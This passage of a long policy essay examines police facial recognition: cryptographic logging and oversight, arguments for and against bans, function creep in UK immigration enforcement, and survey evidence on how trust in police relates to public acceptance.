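Now suppose the detective's colleague searches for suspect 9 and posts nothing. The ledger still contains 18 and 4, the two entries still match, and every check succeeds. A commitment binds people only to the entries they make, so no calculation on 18 and 4 can reveal an unrecorded search. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between a log and real events "cannot be enforced using technological means alone". Yet the public wants assurance on this point. In *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards*, Fraser Sampson (2026), a former British biometrics commissioner, argues that as police gain more biometric powers, they will have to do more to assure people of what they are *not* doing.

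Frankle and colleagues rely partly on two organisations taking part in each request. If an agency asks for data without posting an entry, the company can see this and has a reason to tell the judge, because silence would make it look complicit. If the agency and the company collude, the last defence is that a judge can refuse to accept data as evidence unless the ledger contains the right entries. That defence doesn't work against someone who spies on a love interest, because they never take the results to court.

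The problem is worse for face searches than for Google's records, because a police force that searches its own custody images has no outside company to notice a missing entry. A separate body could hold the database on computers that block any search without a matching entry on the ledger. That would stop the colleague from running an unlogged search on that database, but not on another one. Insiders may be the only people able to report such a search. Braithwaite discusses laws that let a whistleblower prosecute an organisation and keep 25% of the penalty, which would give the officer at the next desk a strong reason to report it.

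Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues (2020) generalised this kind of design in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. Their starting point is that people who share information to answer one question usually give away more than is needed to answer it, and then cannot control what happens to the copies. *Structured transparency* means arranging the flow of information so that it can be used only for the agreed purpose. It has five components, which a face search can illustrate.

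- *Input privacy* means that the police learn nothing about the other faces in the database, and that whoever runs the database does not learn whom the police are looking for.
- *Output privacy* means that nobody can use the results to work out facts about people who were not the subject of the search.
- *Input verification* confirms that the image really came from the doorbell camera. This would have caught the colleague's photograph, provided that the camera signed its footage digitally.
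- *Output verification* confirms that the approved software produced the result, at the approved threshold.
- *Flow governance* determines who can change these rules, for example by requiring a judge and an inspector to agree before the police can search a new database.

These components reduce what the public has to take on trust, but people still choose the rules. The same is true of a related scheme in Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, which applies cryptography to laws that the public is not allowed to read. Proof that officials obeyed a rule does little to reassure people who cannot find out whether the rule is fair.

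### Who oversees the overseers

Every safeguard so far relies on someone, whether a judge, an inspector or a programmer. O'Neill argues that this is unavoidable because even elaborate measures to prevent betrayal must rest on trust: "At some point we just have to trust." An inspector of inspectors would also have to be trusted. Frankle and colleagues' system also depends on trust, since they treat police and companies as potentially malicious but assume that the courts follow the procedure honestly.

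Defenders of accountability can concede this and still reduce how much trust their systems require. A chain of supervisors is only as reliable as the one at the top. Braithwaite would instead arrange the guardians in a circle, where auditors, ombudsmen, courts and campaign groups each hold the others to account. The public then only has to trust that the guardians will not all fail at once. Frankle and colleagues use the same principle to create the keys for their zero-knowledge arguments. They propose that several institutions generate the keys together, because anyone who kept the random numbers behind the keys could forge proofs. The keys are safe if at least one institution is honest and destroys its share of those numbers.

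Rival overseers help only if their failures are independent. If three overseers each miss 30% of abuses and their failures are unrelated, only 2.7% of abuses will escape all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if they all work from the same police log, they will all miss every search that the log omits, and a fourth overseer using that log would miss them too. Three bodies that depend on one minister for their budgets have a similar weakness. Giving each overseer a different source of evidence, such as server records, complaints or whistleblowers, is therefore better than simply appointing more overseers.

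Public evidence reduces the dependence on official overseers further, but only if outsiders can use it. O'Neill points out that a flood of information may add to confusion, and that people who know their words will become public may "massage the truth". She thinks people place trust well when they can trace a claim to its source and do some checking. The Met's raw deployment counts allow this, as the Uxbridge error showed. Very few people could check a cryptographic proof themselves, but the rest could choose whom to trust to check it for them. Someone who distrusts both the police and the official inspector, for example, could ask a campaign group's mathematician.

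All these arrangements also need a public that cares about the results. Madison called his checks "auxiliary precautions" and regarded the government's dependence on the people as the main control. *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians* (Lie-Panis, 2026) similarly treats institutions as resting on informal social pressure as well as on law. A minister who expects no one to mind can ignore an inspector's damning report. Distrustful citizens may apply this pressure better than trusting ones, and Viola and Laidler suggest that mistrust can sometimes be the most promising protection for rights under surveillance.

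But public pressure may fail a minority. Madison warned that a majority united by a common interest would leave the rights of the minority insecure. He doubted that a ruler independent of the people would protect those rights, since such a ruler might side with the majority. He hoped that a large society would contain so many different interests that an unjust majority would seldom form. London is large and diverse, yet most residents support live facial recognition. The technology wrongly flagged few people there in 2024–25, but most of them were Black. If a few communities bear most of the errors, the majority has little reason to press for a remedy. Those communities would need overseers and courts that act on a well-founded complaint however few people share it.

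## The case for refusing the technology

A safeguard has to last as long as the equipment it controls, and people who would refuse facial recognition altogether don't believe that any safeguard will. A court or inspector can protect a minority only while it keeps its powers, and a later government can take those powers away.

Woodrow Hartzog, an American law professor, and the philosopher Evan Selinger have argued for a ban on facial recognition since their essay *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*. In *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), they explain how faces differ from fingerprints. A camera can capture faces from far away, in bulk and without anyone's knowledge, and a person who hides her face looks suspicious. They note that the FBI could search about 640 million photographs but held only 145 million fingerprint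 records.

In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog calls what people stand to lose "obscurity." A woman on a busy street is visible to hundreds of strangers, but she is obscure because none of them can easily find out who she is. Facial recognition removes that protection. People then stop expecting it as they get used to harmless-looking uses of the technology, and American law does little to restore it. Selinger and Hartzog think better accuracy would not help and might make a system more dangerous, because officials would want to use it more often.

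The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, also wants a ban on police use, "whether it is fully accurate or not". In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) makes the EFF's case with a different emphasis, arguing that the police have shown they cannot be trusted with the technology. Officers routinely arrest the person the software ranks as the most likely match, even though under their own rules a match is only a lead. Better policing could in principle answer that complaint, but not Hartzog and Selinger's argument, which applies even to a force that everyone rightly trusts, because today's police chief cannot bind her successors.

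Few opponents of the technology reject it in every case. Stark (2019) compares facial recognition to plutonium and would ban it "for almost all practical purposes". In August 2026, the EFF, Big Brother Watch, Liberty and five other groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt its live cameras. They objected to the force's description of the technology as "just another tool", according to Collings (2026) in *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*. Yet Liberty, a British civil liberties group, wants a pause, not a permanent ban. According to its *Facial Recognition* page, it would later allow searches to find missing people, to find suspects in serious crimes and to prevent imminent threats to life.

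The argument for refusal rests on four premises:

1. Cameras and databases outlast the government that installs them.
2. A government can repeal a rule faster than anyone can remove the equipment.
3. Surveillance normally spreads beyond its original purpose.
4. The harm falls mostly on people with little power to complain.

If all four are true, the safeguards will probably fail one day, the failure will affect more people than the original plan did, and few of them will be able to reverse it.

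### Equipment that outlasts its rules

British politics shows how a government might inherit a system built for milder purposes. In November 2025, the Labour government was about to try live facial recognition at Holyhead, a Welsh ferry port, to catch people returning after deportation. A month earlier, the opposition Conservatives had suggested using the technology more widely in a drive to deport 150,000 people a year, according to PublicTechnology's *Home Office trials live facial recognition to catch returning deportees* (2025).

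Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) found that North Tyneside and Preston councils each run more than 100 cameras that scan faces, partly to deter anti-social behaviour. The function comes built into new AI cameras. Other councils own such cameras and have not used the function, but they would only need to switch it on.

Authorities can also stop using equipment, however. Essex Police paused its live cameras after a University of Cambridge study found racial bias, and several American cities have cancelled contracts for licence plate readers. Databases are harder to give up because the state also needs them for other purposes. Britain would keep its passport photographs even if the police never searched them again. The first premise is therefore stronger for databases than for cameras.

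The second premise seems right, but it supports a ban less than it appears to, because a ban can be repealed too. If there is a 5% chance each year that a government will repeal a safeguard or stop enforcing it, the safeguard has only a 36% chance of lasting twenty years (0.95^20), and the same calculation applies to a ban. Defenders of bans can reply that after a repeal the government still has to buy cameras, train officers and face a public argument, whereas a police force that already has the cameras needs only a new policy document. That is a real advantage, though a smaller one in a town where ordinary CCTV can scan faces after a change of settings.

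### From a ferry port to visa overstayers

The Home Office's use of live facial recognition for immigration enforcement is a well-documented case of function creep. Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2025) described a "time-limited" trial at a port, aimed only at people who returned in breach of a deportation order. South Wales Police and Greater Manchester Police supplied staff and equipment, so the immigration service could begin without buying its own system.

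The second version of Immigration Enforcement's policy, from February 2026, dropped the time limit, allowed for more than one port and added people wanted for immigration-related crimes to the watchlist. The next big change, in October, extended the policy to administrative cases, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). In these cases, officers suspect someone of breaking immigration rules but not of a crime. Big Brother Watch called the extension a difference in kind.

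In November, *Britain's facial recognition drive is turning sinister* (Harkness, 2026) described plans to use cameras in public places and transport hubs to find people who had overstayed their visas. By early December, immigration officers had tested cameras in Manchester, according to an LBC report summarised in *UK Home Office deployed live facial…* (Crow's Nest, 2026). The change took about fourteen months.

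The Home Office published the successive policies, which require a human decision before officers act on an alert, and an elected government is entitled to enforce immigration law. But the department that wanted to use the cameras also wrote and rewrote the limits on their use. The senior internal oversight body is Immigration Enforcement's Emerging Technology Team, and Immigration Enforcement bases its *IE LFR Legal Mandate* on "implied powers" from a 1971 Act. Harkness found on 5 November that the relevant documents had disappeared from the government's website. She also reports that the Holyhead trial led to three arrests in nine days, which is weak evidence for a national expansion.

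Even the first version of the policy said it would evolve to reflect "accepted use". If the government treats acceptance of one use as grounds for the next, public acceptance will not limit how the technology is used.

Other British cases follow the same course. Liberty Investigates' *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database* reports that the searches date back to at least 2019 and numbered more than 300 in the first nine months of 2023. The Metropolitan Police scaled back a plan for fixed live cameras in London's West End and began in Croydon instead, but in June 2026 it announced fixed cameras for the West End after all.

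These examples show that function creep happens and that a retreat may be temporary. How often function creep happens is still unclear, because campaigners look for systems that spread and have little reason to report on those that don't. The premise is better supported for facial recognition in Britain than for surveillance in general.

### People who cannot easily complain

Selinger and Hartzog argue that governments have historically aimed surveillance at immigrants, religious dissenters, poor people and people of colour. They cite Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in January 2020 in front of his wife and young daughters and held for almost 30 hours. Williams later wrote that even accurate software would worry him, because he did not want officers at his daughters' door after a protest the government disliked.

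Williams and Shaun Thompson both fought back in public, so people whom the police misidentify are not always powerless. Immigration cases are better examples of powerlessness. The3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, warns that errors in Home Office records could put the wrong people on a watchlist. Someone whose right to stay depends on the Home Office has a reason not to challenge it, and often cannot vote. Someone who skips a protest for fear of the cameras has even weaker grounds for a complaint, because no officer has done anything to her.

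Poor neighbourhoods also suffer a good deal of crime, however, and their residents lose some protection if the police give up a tool that catches violent offenders. Unequal harm is a strong reason to limit the technology, but it justifies a complete ban only if the harm to these communities exceeds the protection they would lose.

### What bans have done

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Aaron Peskin, the ordinance's sponsor, told Reason magazine that he had yet to hear of a benefit that outweighed the potential for officials to use the technology "for coercive and oppressive ends". In August 2020, Selinger and Hartzog listed 13 cities with bans on government use, most of them in California and Massachusetts. These laws generally did not cover businesses. Common Dreams (2021) named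 Portland, Oregon, as the only city whose ban also applied to private companies.

Some bans did not last. Virginia barred local police from using the technology without the legislature's approval in 2021, then permitted it within limits the following year. New Orleans banned it in December 2020 and in July 2022 let the police use it to look for suspects in violent crimes.

Police have also relied on other agencies' software. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies for at least five face searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. In Austin, Texas, which restricted the technology in 2020, officers had received the results of at least 13 searches by a neighbouring force. These numbers are small but include only the requests that left a record.

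New Orleans police used facial recognition outside the city's rules on a much larger scale. In May 2025, the Washington Post revealed that they had for about two years received automatic alerts from Project NOLA, a private non-profit with more than 200 facial recognition cameras. When a camera recognised someone on Project NOLA's watchlist, an app sent the person's location to officers' phones. City rules allowed the police to search for particular suspects and required them to report those searches to the council, but did not allow continuous scanning. The police superintendent had suspended the alerts in April while she reviewed whether they were lawful.

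Project NOLA shows that a private operator can help police officers evade either a ban or regulation. People often cite the case as proof that the police will get round a ban, but New Orleans had already replaced its outright ban with regulation when the alerts began.

The European Union chose a ban with exceptions. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in publicly accessible places, except where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

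- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- to find a suspect in a listed serious crime, such as murder or rape, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A member state must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. A judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance, although in an emergency the police may start first and apply within 24 hours.

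Article 5 of the EU's AI Act would rule out much of what British police do, including live searches for shoplifters or for people who have overstayed a visa. But it does not ban retrospective searches, which come under looser rules elsewhere in the Act, or cover shops that scan customers for their own purposes. The Act's preamble also excludes border control from "publicly accessible spaces", so a trial like Holyhead's might not have been banned.

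Liberty's response to the British government's 2025–26 consultation supports a similar model. Hartzog, by contrast, thinks the Act resembles American laws that speed up the slide towards mass surveillance. They disagree about whether an exception will stay narrow. Article 5 makes expansion harder than the Home Office's policy did, because legislators would have to amend the Act in public. But a government can still widen its watchlists up to the limits of the exceptions.

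### Whether regulation would leak less

The most obvious drawback of a ban is that the police would catch fewer offenders. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office credits the technology with helping to catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, points to the arrests that followed the Met's live alerts. Neither source shows how many of these people the police would have found anyway, but they probably would not have found them all.

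Gikay, a legal scholar at Brunel University of London, also argues that bans prevent governments from gathering the evidence they need to write good rules. This is partly right. A ban would keep anyone from learning how many wanted people the cameras find on a real high street, or how officers treat the people they stop. But it need not prevent researchers from measuring error rates with volunteers.

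He adds that campaigners once opposed CCTV, which many people now consider indispensable. Hartzog could cite the same history as an example of normalisation, because people who have grown used to a technology are poor judges of whether they were right to accept it. The history alone does not show which view is right.

Private use is a more awkward problem for people who want to refuse the technology. A ban on police systems leaves shops free to scan their customers and pass what they find to officers, as Liberty says some already do. Gikay points out that private operators are exempt from many of the duties that public bodies have, such as assessing a system's effect on equality. A police ban could therefore move surveillance to places with weaker safeguards. Portland banned both police and private use. Gikay would apply the new British law only to law enforcement and leave businesses to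 data protection and other existing rules, so the gap between public and private duties would remain.

Gikay, like JUSTICE, would tighten the rules as the risk rises rather than ban facial recognition outright. He would also prohibit its use for some offences and have a single body enforce standards and handle complaints. Legal use under such rules leaves records for an inspector to examine, whereas police in a city with a ban may leave none when they ask another agency to run a search for them.

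A ban, however, makes misconduct easier to recognise. Where face searches are routine, an officer who looks up his ex-wife's new partner is hard to distinguish from thousands of colleagues with legitimate reasons to search. If all searches are illegal, any search he runs is evidence against him. Regulation still makes searches easier to find, and the American record does not show which approach allows fewer violations overall. San Francisco's ban had few recorded evasions, while New Orleans's regulated system failed to prevent two years of continuous scanning.

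Refusers also fear that regulation is meant to expand the technology's use. In December 2025, the minister wrote in the Home Office's *Law enforcement use of biometrics facial recognition* that use "at significantly greater scale" required a more specific legal framework. The government's plan of November 2026, set out in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, would create an independent body with power to enforce standards, but would also give "other public bodies" a legal framework for using the technology. This supports Hartzog's claim that law can speed up the spread of surveillance. Gikay would reply that surveillance is already spreading without such a law, and that calling for a ban protects nobody in the meantime because Parliament is unlikely to pass one.

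## Whether people who trust the police accept facial recognition more

In British surveys, people who trust the police are much more likely to support police facial recognition than people who don't. But in the most detailed recent national survey, about two in five people with little or no trust in the police also supported it.

### Support at each level of trust

That survey, the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), ran online in January 2025. The researchers invited a random sample of 9,676 people aged 16 and over from a panel in England and Wales, and 3,920 gave usable answers, a response rate of 40%. They invited extra people from ethnic minorities and from South Wales, then weighted the answers to match the population. The Home Office has an interest in the result because it wants the police to use the technology more, but POST notes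 that independent researchers, including teams at King's College London and the Alan Turing Institute, found similar levels of support.

People who trusted the police less were much less likely to support police use of facial recognition. Overall, 64% of respondents supported it, 11% opposed it, and the rest took neither side or did not know. Only 14% supported it strongly, and only 25% had heard more than a little about how the police use it.

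| Trust in the police | Respondents | Support facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Completely | 298 | 81% |
| Somewhat | 2,386 | 72% |
| Not very much | 900 | 46% |
| Not at all | 306 | 30% |

Even among people with no trust at all, only 39% opposed the technology, while 30% supported it. In a group of 306 people, that nine-point gap is within the margin of error.

These figures give a rough idea of how much more support the technology might have if everyone trusted the police. Multiplying the number of people at each level of trust by their rate of support gives the current total:

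(298 × 0.81 + 2,386 × 0.72 + 900 × 0.46 + 306 × 0.30) ÷ 3,890 ≈ 63%

Now suppose that the 1,206 people with little or no trust came to support facial recognition at the same rate as those who trust the police somewhat:

(298 × 0.81 + 2,386 × 0.72 + 1,206 × 0.72) ÷ 3,890 ≈ 73%

Total support would rise by nearly ten points. The calculation uses unweighted numbers of respondents, so it starts from 63% rather than the published 64%. It also assumes that trust causes the whole difference in support.

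Even on that generous assumption, most of the support for facial recognition does not depend on winning over people who distrust the police. The same arithmetic suggests that 42% of people with little or no trust already support the technology, that they make up about a fifth of its supporters, and that about half of the people who do not support it trust the police. The empirical claim that the public will not accept the technology without trust is therefore too strong, at least for the kind of acceptance that surveys measure. The figures fit well with the weaker claim that trust makes acceptance more likely.

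The order of the questions may have affected the link between trust and acceptance. The Home Office began by asking about trust in eight institutions, including the police, and did not mention facial recognition until later. Thinking about the cameras therefore could not have influenced people's answers about trust. But people who had just said they distrusted the police may have wanted their later answers to be consistent with that.

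### The officer with the phone

The Home Office also described four uses of facial recognition and asked how acceptable each one was.

| Use | Always acceptable | Usually | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective, to identify a suspect | 36% | 45% | 16% | 1% |
| Live, to find vulnerable people | 31% | 35% | 26% | 5% |
| Live, to find suspects | 24% | 35% | 29% | 8% |
| Operator-initiated, to check an identity | 17% | 32% | 34% | 11% |

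Surprisingly, operator-initiated facial recognition came last, even though live cameras are far more controversial and the Home Office told respondents that the officer had reasonable grounds for the stop.

Research for the data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests an explanation. In its survey of 3,216 UK adults in February 2025, 61% were comfortable with operator-initiated use, compared with 77% for searches of footage after an incident. Many people felt that this phone app gave individual officers too much responsibility, and some focus group members worried about "bad apples". Their doubts were more about the officer than the software. People can trust the police as an institution without wanting to depend on the judgement of whichever officer stops them, so a general question about trust in the police will miss this concern.

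### Privacy, legitimacy and worry about crime

Bradford and colleagues studied how trust relates to people's other reasons for accepting or rejecting live facial recognition. They used a survey of Londoners carried out for the London Policing Ethics Panel, which published its report on the technology in May 2019. The survey covered whether people trusted the police to do the right thing, whether they thought the police shared their values and used power appropriately, how much they expected the technology to intrude on people's lives, and how much they worried about crime. The researchers then compared how well these attitudes predicted acceptance.

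Concern about privacy was the strongest predictor, and legitimacy seemed to ease that concern more than trust did. If the relationship is causal, a law passed by Parliament might do more than good arrest figures to reassure people who object that nobody gave the police this power.

A survey can in principle show whether trust in the police makes people worry less about privacy or makes them more willing to accept facial recognition despite their worry. For example, it might cover 100 people who trust the police and 100 who do not. If trust reduces worry, perhaps 30 of the trusting group and 60 of the distrustful group will be worried, but worried people in both groups will reject facial recognition equally often. If trust instead makes people more willing to accept it despite their worry, 60 in each group might be worried, but the worried people who trust the police will accept it more often.

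Yesberg and colleagues report that judgements about the police predicted acceptance of facial recognition much better than worry about crime did. They infer that trust in the people using the technology matters more than the purpose it serves. That inference is too strong, because worry about crime is a poor measure of how much people value the purpose. Someone who worries about burglary may doubt that a camera van will prevent it, and someone who feels safe may still want the police to catch murderers.

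The Home Office's results show that purpose matters a good deal. 79% of respondents thought live facial recognition always or usually acceptable in areas with high levels of crime, compared with 36% in areas with low levels. Trust can matter too, because it helps to predict who supports facial recognition, while purpose helps to predict which uses they support. If nearly everyone wants the police to catch murderers, that wish cannot explain why one person supports the cameras and her neighbour does not, but it can explain why both of them accept one use and reject another.

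An ICO survey found that people with positive views of the police were more likely to be comfortable with facial recognition. But the strongest predictors of discomfort were concerns about civil liberties, privacy and the police relying too much on the technology.

### Ethnicity, age and politics in London

The Home Office found that White respondents and people aged 55 and over were more likely to support police facial recognition, while Black respondents and people under 35 were more likely to oppose it. Asian respondents were more likely than others to say the police should never use live cameras to find suspects. People from ethnic minorities were also more likely to say they would avoid, or consider avoiding, an area with live cameras. The Home Office warns that other characteristics may explain these differences better than ethnicity or age.

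London has better data on particular groups. The Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime, MOPAC (2026), interviews more than 19,000 Londoners a year in their homes. In the year to March 2026, 71% trusted the Metropolitan Police. In the late 2022 round of the survey, 80% supported using live facial recognition to identify serious criminals. The table shows how many percentage points each group was above or below these London-wide figures.

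| Group | Trust in the Met, 2025–26 | Support for live facial recognition, late 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| White British | −2 | 0 |
| Asian | +6 | +7 |
| Black | −8 | −5 |
| Mixed ethnicity | −14 | −8 |
| LGBT+ | −14 | −22 |
| Under 25 | +1 | −6 |
| 65 and over | +5 | +8 |

Groups that trust the Met less generally support the cameras less. The exception is young Londoners, who trust the force about as much as everyone else but support facial recognition less, so distrust is unlikely to be their main reason. Black Londoners' support was five points below average when the purpose was to identify serious criminals, but only two points below when it was to find people wanted by the courts. The comparison is rough because the two columns are about three years apart.

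In the same survey, Londoners who disagreed that they could trust the Met were about 25 percentage points less likely to support live facial recognition. Since around 80% of all Londoners supported it, this implies that more than half of those who distrusted the force also supported it. That share is higher than the Home Office's figures for distrustful people, perhaps because MOPAC asked about using the technology for a purpose that few people would reject.

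MOPAC's statistical analysis of its 2024–25 survey found that people who trusted the Met were more likely to support police tactics, including some of the more intrusive ones, even after accounting for demographic characteristics and borough. Trust also made more difference to support than confidence, which MOPAC measures by asking whether the police do a good job locally. People apparently distinguish between how well the police perform and whether they can be trusted with more power.

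Recent polling suggests that Londoners' trust in the Met now differs more by party than by ethnicity. The Police Foundation's *A safer city through technology?* (2026) surveyed just over 1,000 people and found that 50% of White Londoners and 46% of those from ethnic minorities trusted the force, compared with 62% of Labour voters and 31% of Green voters. Grouping ethnic minorities together hides some variation, because Asian Londoners' high trust offsets the lower trust of Black Londoners and those of mixed ethnicity. However, the gap between Labour and Green voters is larger than any of the ethnic differences in MOPAC's data.

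The two surveys differ on how many Londoners trust the Met. MOPAC's *Public Voice Performance Overview* put the figure at 70% in the year to June 2026, while the Police Foundation put it at about 50%. People may speak more favourably about the police to an interviewer in their home, and the wording of the questions may also matter. If the government allowed live facial recognition only where at least 60% of residents trusted their force, London would qualify under MOPAC's survey but not under the Police Foundation's.

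Support for the cameras varies less between polls. MOPAC found that 77% of Londoners supported using live facial recognition to identify violent criminals, down seven points in a year. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reports an Opinium poll, commissioned by a company that sells facial verification, in which 70% supported at least some police use of facial recognition, but half saw a risk of racial bias and two-thirds worried that errors could lead to the arrest of innocent people. The Police Foundation found that 33% of Londoners supported the police using AI in general and 40% opposed it, though most of the specific uses it described, such as linking crimes, had at least 60% support.

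### What Americans thought in 2019

*More Than Half of U.S. Adults Trust Law Enforcement* (Smith, 2019) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 4,272 US adults in June 2019. Their answers about facial recognition depended heavily on who was using it. While 56% trusted law enforcement agencies to use it responsibly, only 36% trusted technology companies and 18% trusted advertisers. Most (59%) thought it acceptable for the police to use it to look for security threats in public places, but only 15% thought it acceptable for advertisers to use it to study how people respond to their displays. The police and advertisers had different purposes, so these figures cannot show how much of the difference in acceptance was due to trust.

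Black Americans were more likely than White Americans to distrust the police with facial recognition (34% against 27%), but much less likely to distrust technology companies with it (34% against 55%). Distrust of the police was therefore not simply part of a general suspicion of powerful organisations.

Acceptance also differed by race. In 2019, 64% of White adults, 55% of Hispanic adults and 47% of Black adults approved of the police using facial recognition to look for threats. Opposition accounted for only a small part of the 17-point gap between White and Black adults, since 17% of Black adults called this use unacceptable, four points more than White adults. The rest of the gap came from the larger share of Black adults who were unsure or had never heard of the technology.

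Only 42% of adults under 30 found police use acceptable and 24% found it unacceptable, compared with 76% and 6% of those aged 65 and over. Yet 49% of the younger group trusted the police to use the technology responsibly, so at least 7% must have trusted the police with it without finding this use acceptable. By the same reasoning, at least 9% of the oldest group accepted police use without trusting the police to use the technology responsibly. As in London, distrust alone does not explain why young people are less supportive.

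The Home Office asked whether people trusted the police in general, while Pew asked whether they trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly. Someone who dislikes facial recognition will probably doubt that anyone can use it responsibly, so Pew's measure of trust partly measures acceptance. A close match between trust and acceptance in Pew's data is therefore weaker evidence that trust influences acceptance than a similar match in the Home Office's data would be.

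In *Public perceptions about the police's use of facial recognition technologies*, Mesch and Lam (2025) analysed another Pew survey, of 5,307 US residents. They found that Americans expected both benefits and harms from police use, and that privacy concerns and familiarity with the technology were critical in explaining those expectations.

TechRadar's *Trump backs Flock license plate cameras* (2026) reports that 47% of the US public oppose the licence plate cameras sold by Flock, a surveillance company, and that three police officers have been arrested over alleged misuse. The 47% figure is about three times the share of Americans who called police facial recognition unacceptable in Pew's 2019 survey. The surveys asked about different technologies, so the difference doesn't show that Americans have turned against surveillance, but it is a reason not to treat Pew's figures as a guide to current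 opinion.

### What a single survey cannot show

All these surveys are *cross-sectional*, meaning they record each person's attitudes only once. They can show that trust and acceptance are correlated, but not that one causes the other.

Experience with facial recognition may affect people's trust in the police, rather than the reverse. A shopkeeper who sees the police use a camera van to catch a persistent thief may come to trust them more, and a man stopped because of a false match may come to trust them less. Both cases would add to the correlation between trust and acceptance, even though trust in the police had not changed either person's view of facial recognition.

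Trust in the police and acceptance of facial recognition may also have a common cause. MOPAC's model controls for demographic characteristics and borough, but people of the same age and background in the same borough can have very different political beliefs. Suppose Green voters oppose police cameras on principle and distrust the Met because of how it handles protests. Better treatment of protesters might then raise their trust in the force without changing their minds about the cameras.

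The calculation from the Home Office's figures has a similar weakness. It assumes that people who come to trust the police would have the same 72% rate of support as people who trust them now. Many people who trust the police now may have done so since childhood and never had a bad encounter with an officer. Someone who comes to trust them after years of distrust may remain warier of new powers. If trust accounts for only half of the difference in support, raising trust would bring total support to about 68%, not 73%, and if it accounts for none of the difference, support would stay at 63%.

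## Where acceptance and trust part

In the Home Office survey, about two in five people with little or no trust in the police still supported police facial recognition. Trust cannot be their reason, but they may want the police to catch a certain kind of offender whoever operates the camera, expect the law to restrain the police, or think that objecting is pointless. The reason matters because a scandal, a new law or a change of government would affect their support differently in each case.

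### Comfort held steady while trust fell

Two surveys six years apart suggest that the gap between acceptance and trust has widened in Britain. The psychologists Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray compared them in an article republished by the University of Reading. Around January 2020, 79% of 1,107 people in the UK felt comfortable with the police using facial recognition to search for people on a watchlist, and 63% trusted the police to use it responsibly. In January 2026, almost 80% of 1,001 people in England and Wales were comfortable with such searches, but only about 55% trusted the police to use the technology responsibly. So at least 16% of the first sample, and at least roughly 25% of the second, were comfortable without that trust.

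The samples covered different areas, but this cannot explain the whole fall. About 11% of the UK's population lives in Scotland or Northern Ireland. Suppose that the 2020 sample had the same proportion and that every one of those respondents trusted the police. Trust among the English and Welsh respondents would then have been

(63 − 11) ÷ 0.89 ≈ 58%

which is still above 55%, even on an absurdly generous assumption. Recruitment is a bigger worry. The 2020 respondents came from two websites that pay people to complete tasks, and their average age was 34, so a different mix of people in 2026 might account for part of the change.

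The two questions also differ in scope. A person may be comfortable with a search for a wanted burglar but expect the police to use the technology for other things too. Ritchie and Gray found that support for specific uses hardly changed between 2020 and 2026, going from 90% to 89% for criminal investigations and from 86% to 89% for finding missing people. Meanwhile, the government was planning to give forces in England and Wales 50 live camera vans, up from ten. As the fleet grows, people who approve of the purpose but distrust the police have more reason to worry about limits on its use.

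### Trusting the police but refusing them a power

The 2020 British figures come from a larger study by Ritchie, Cartledge and colleagues (2021), *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology*, which covered more than 3,000 people in three countries.

| | UK | Australia | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the police to use it responsibly | 63% | 60% | 53% |
| Trust private companies to use it responsibly | 13% | 12% | 27% |
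| Comfortable with police searches for people on a watchlist | 79% | 78% | 71% |
| Comfortable with police searches for people not on a watchlist | 19% | 21% | 27% |
| Agree with the police using it to track citizens | 24% | 20% | 32% |

Americans trusted the police least but were the most willing to let them track citizens. This mismatch between trust and acceptance appeared only for the broadest uses of surveillance. Americans were less comfortable than the others with watchlist searches, as their lower trust would predict.

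Careless answers may also explain some of the difference. The Americans all came from one paid-task website, Mechanical Turk, whereas the British and Australian samples drew on other sources too. People who click at random on the study's six-point scale will agree half the time, which pulls every figure toward 50%. Every American figure in the table is closer to 50% than the British one. If 30% of the Americans had clicked at random and the rest had answered exactly as the British did, comfort with watchlist searches would have been 70% and agreement with tracking 32%, almost exactly what the researchers found. But trust in the police would have been 59%, well above the actual 53%. The researchers checked the quality of their data, so 30% is surely too high. Still, Americans' lower trust in the police is a firmer finding than their greater tolerance of tracking.

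In Britain, 63% trusted the police to use the technology responsibly but only 24% agreed with tracking, so at least 39% trusted the police but did not agree with tracking. They may think that responsible police wouldn't want to use the technology that way. Even without a comparison between countries, this counts against the idea that people who regard the police as legitimate leave the choice of tools to them.

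### Four governments and one technology

Trust varies far more between countries than within Britain, so international surveys should show its effect on acceptance clearly. *Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) reports a survey of 6,633 people in China, Germany, the UK and the US, conducted through mobile apps in August and September 2019. Among the 6,099 who had heard of facial recognition, 67% in China accepted its use in general, compared with 50% in the UK, 48% in the US and 38% in Germany. *Facial Recognition: A cross-national Survey on Public Acceptance, Privacy, and Discrimination* (Steinacker, Meckel and colleagues, 2020) reports the whole sample's views on government and on the use of facial recognition in public.

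| Country | Trust government somewhat or a lot | Accept facial recognition in public | Oppose it | Think their government has misused surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 85% | 50% | 22% | 13% |
| Germany | 55% | 37% | 39% | 46% |
| US | 52% | 35% | 38% | 54% |
| UK | 47% | 39% | 33% | 41% |

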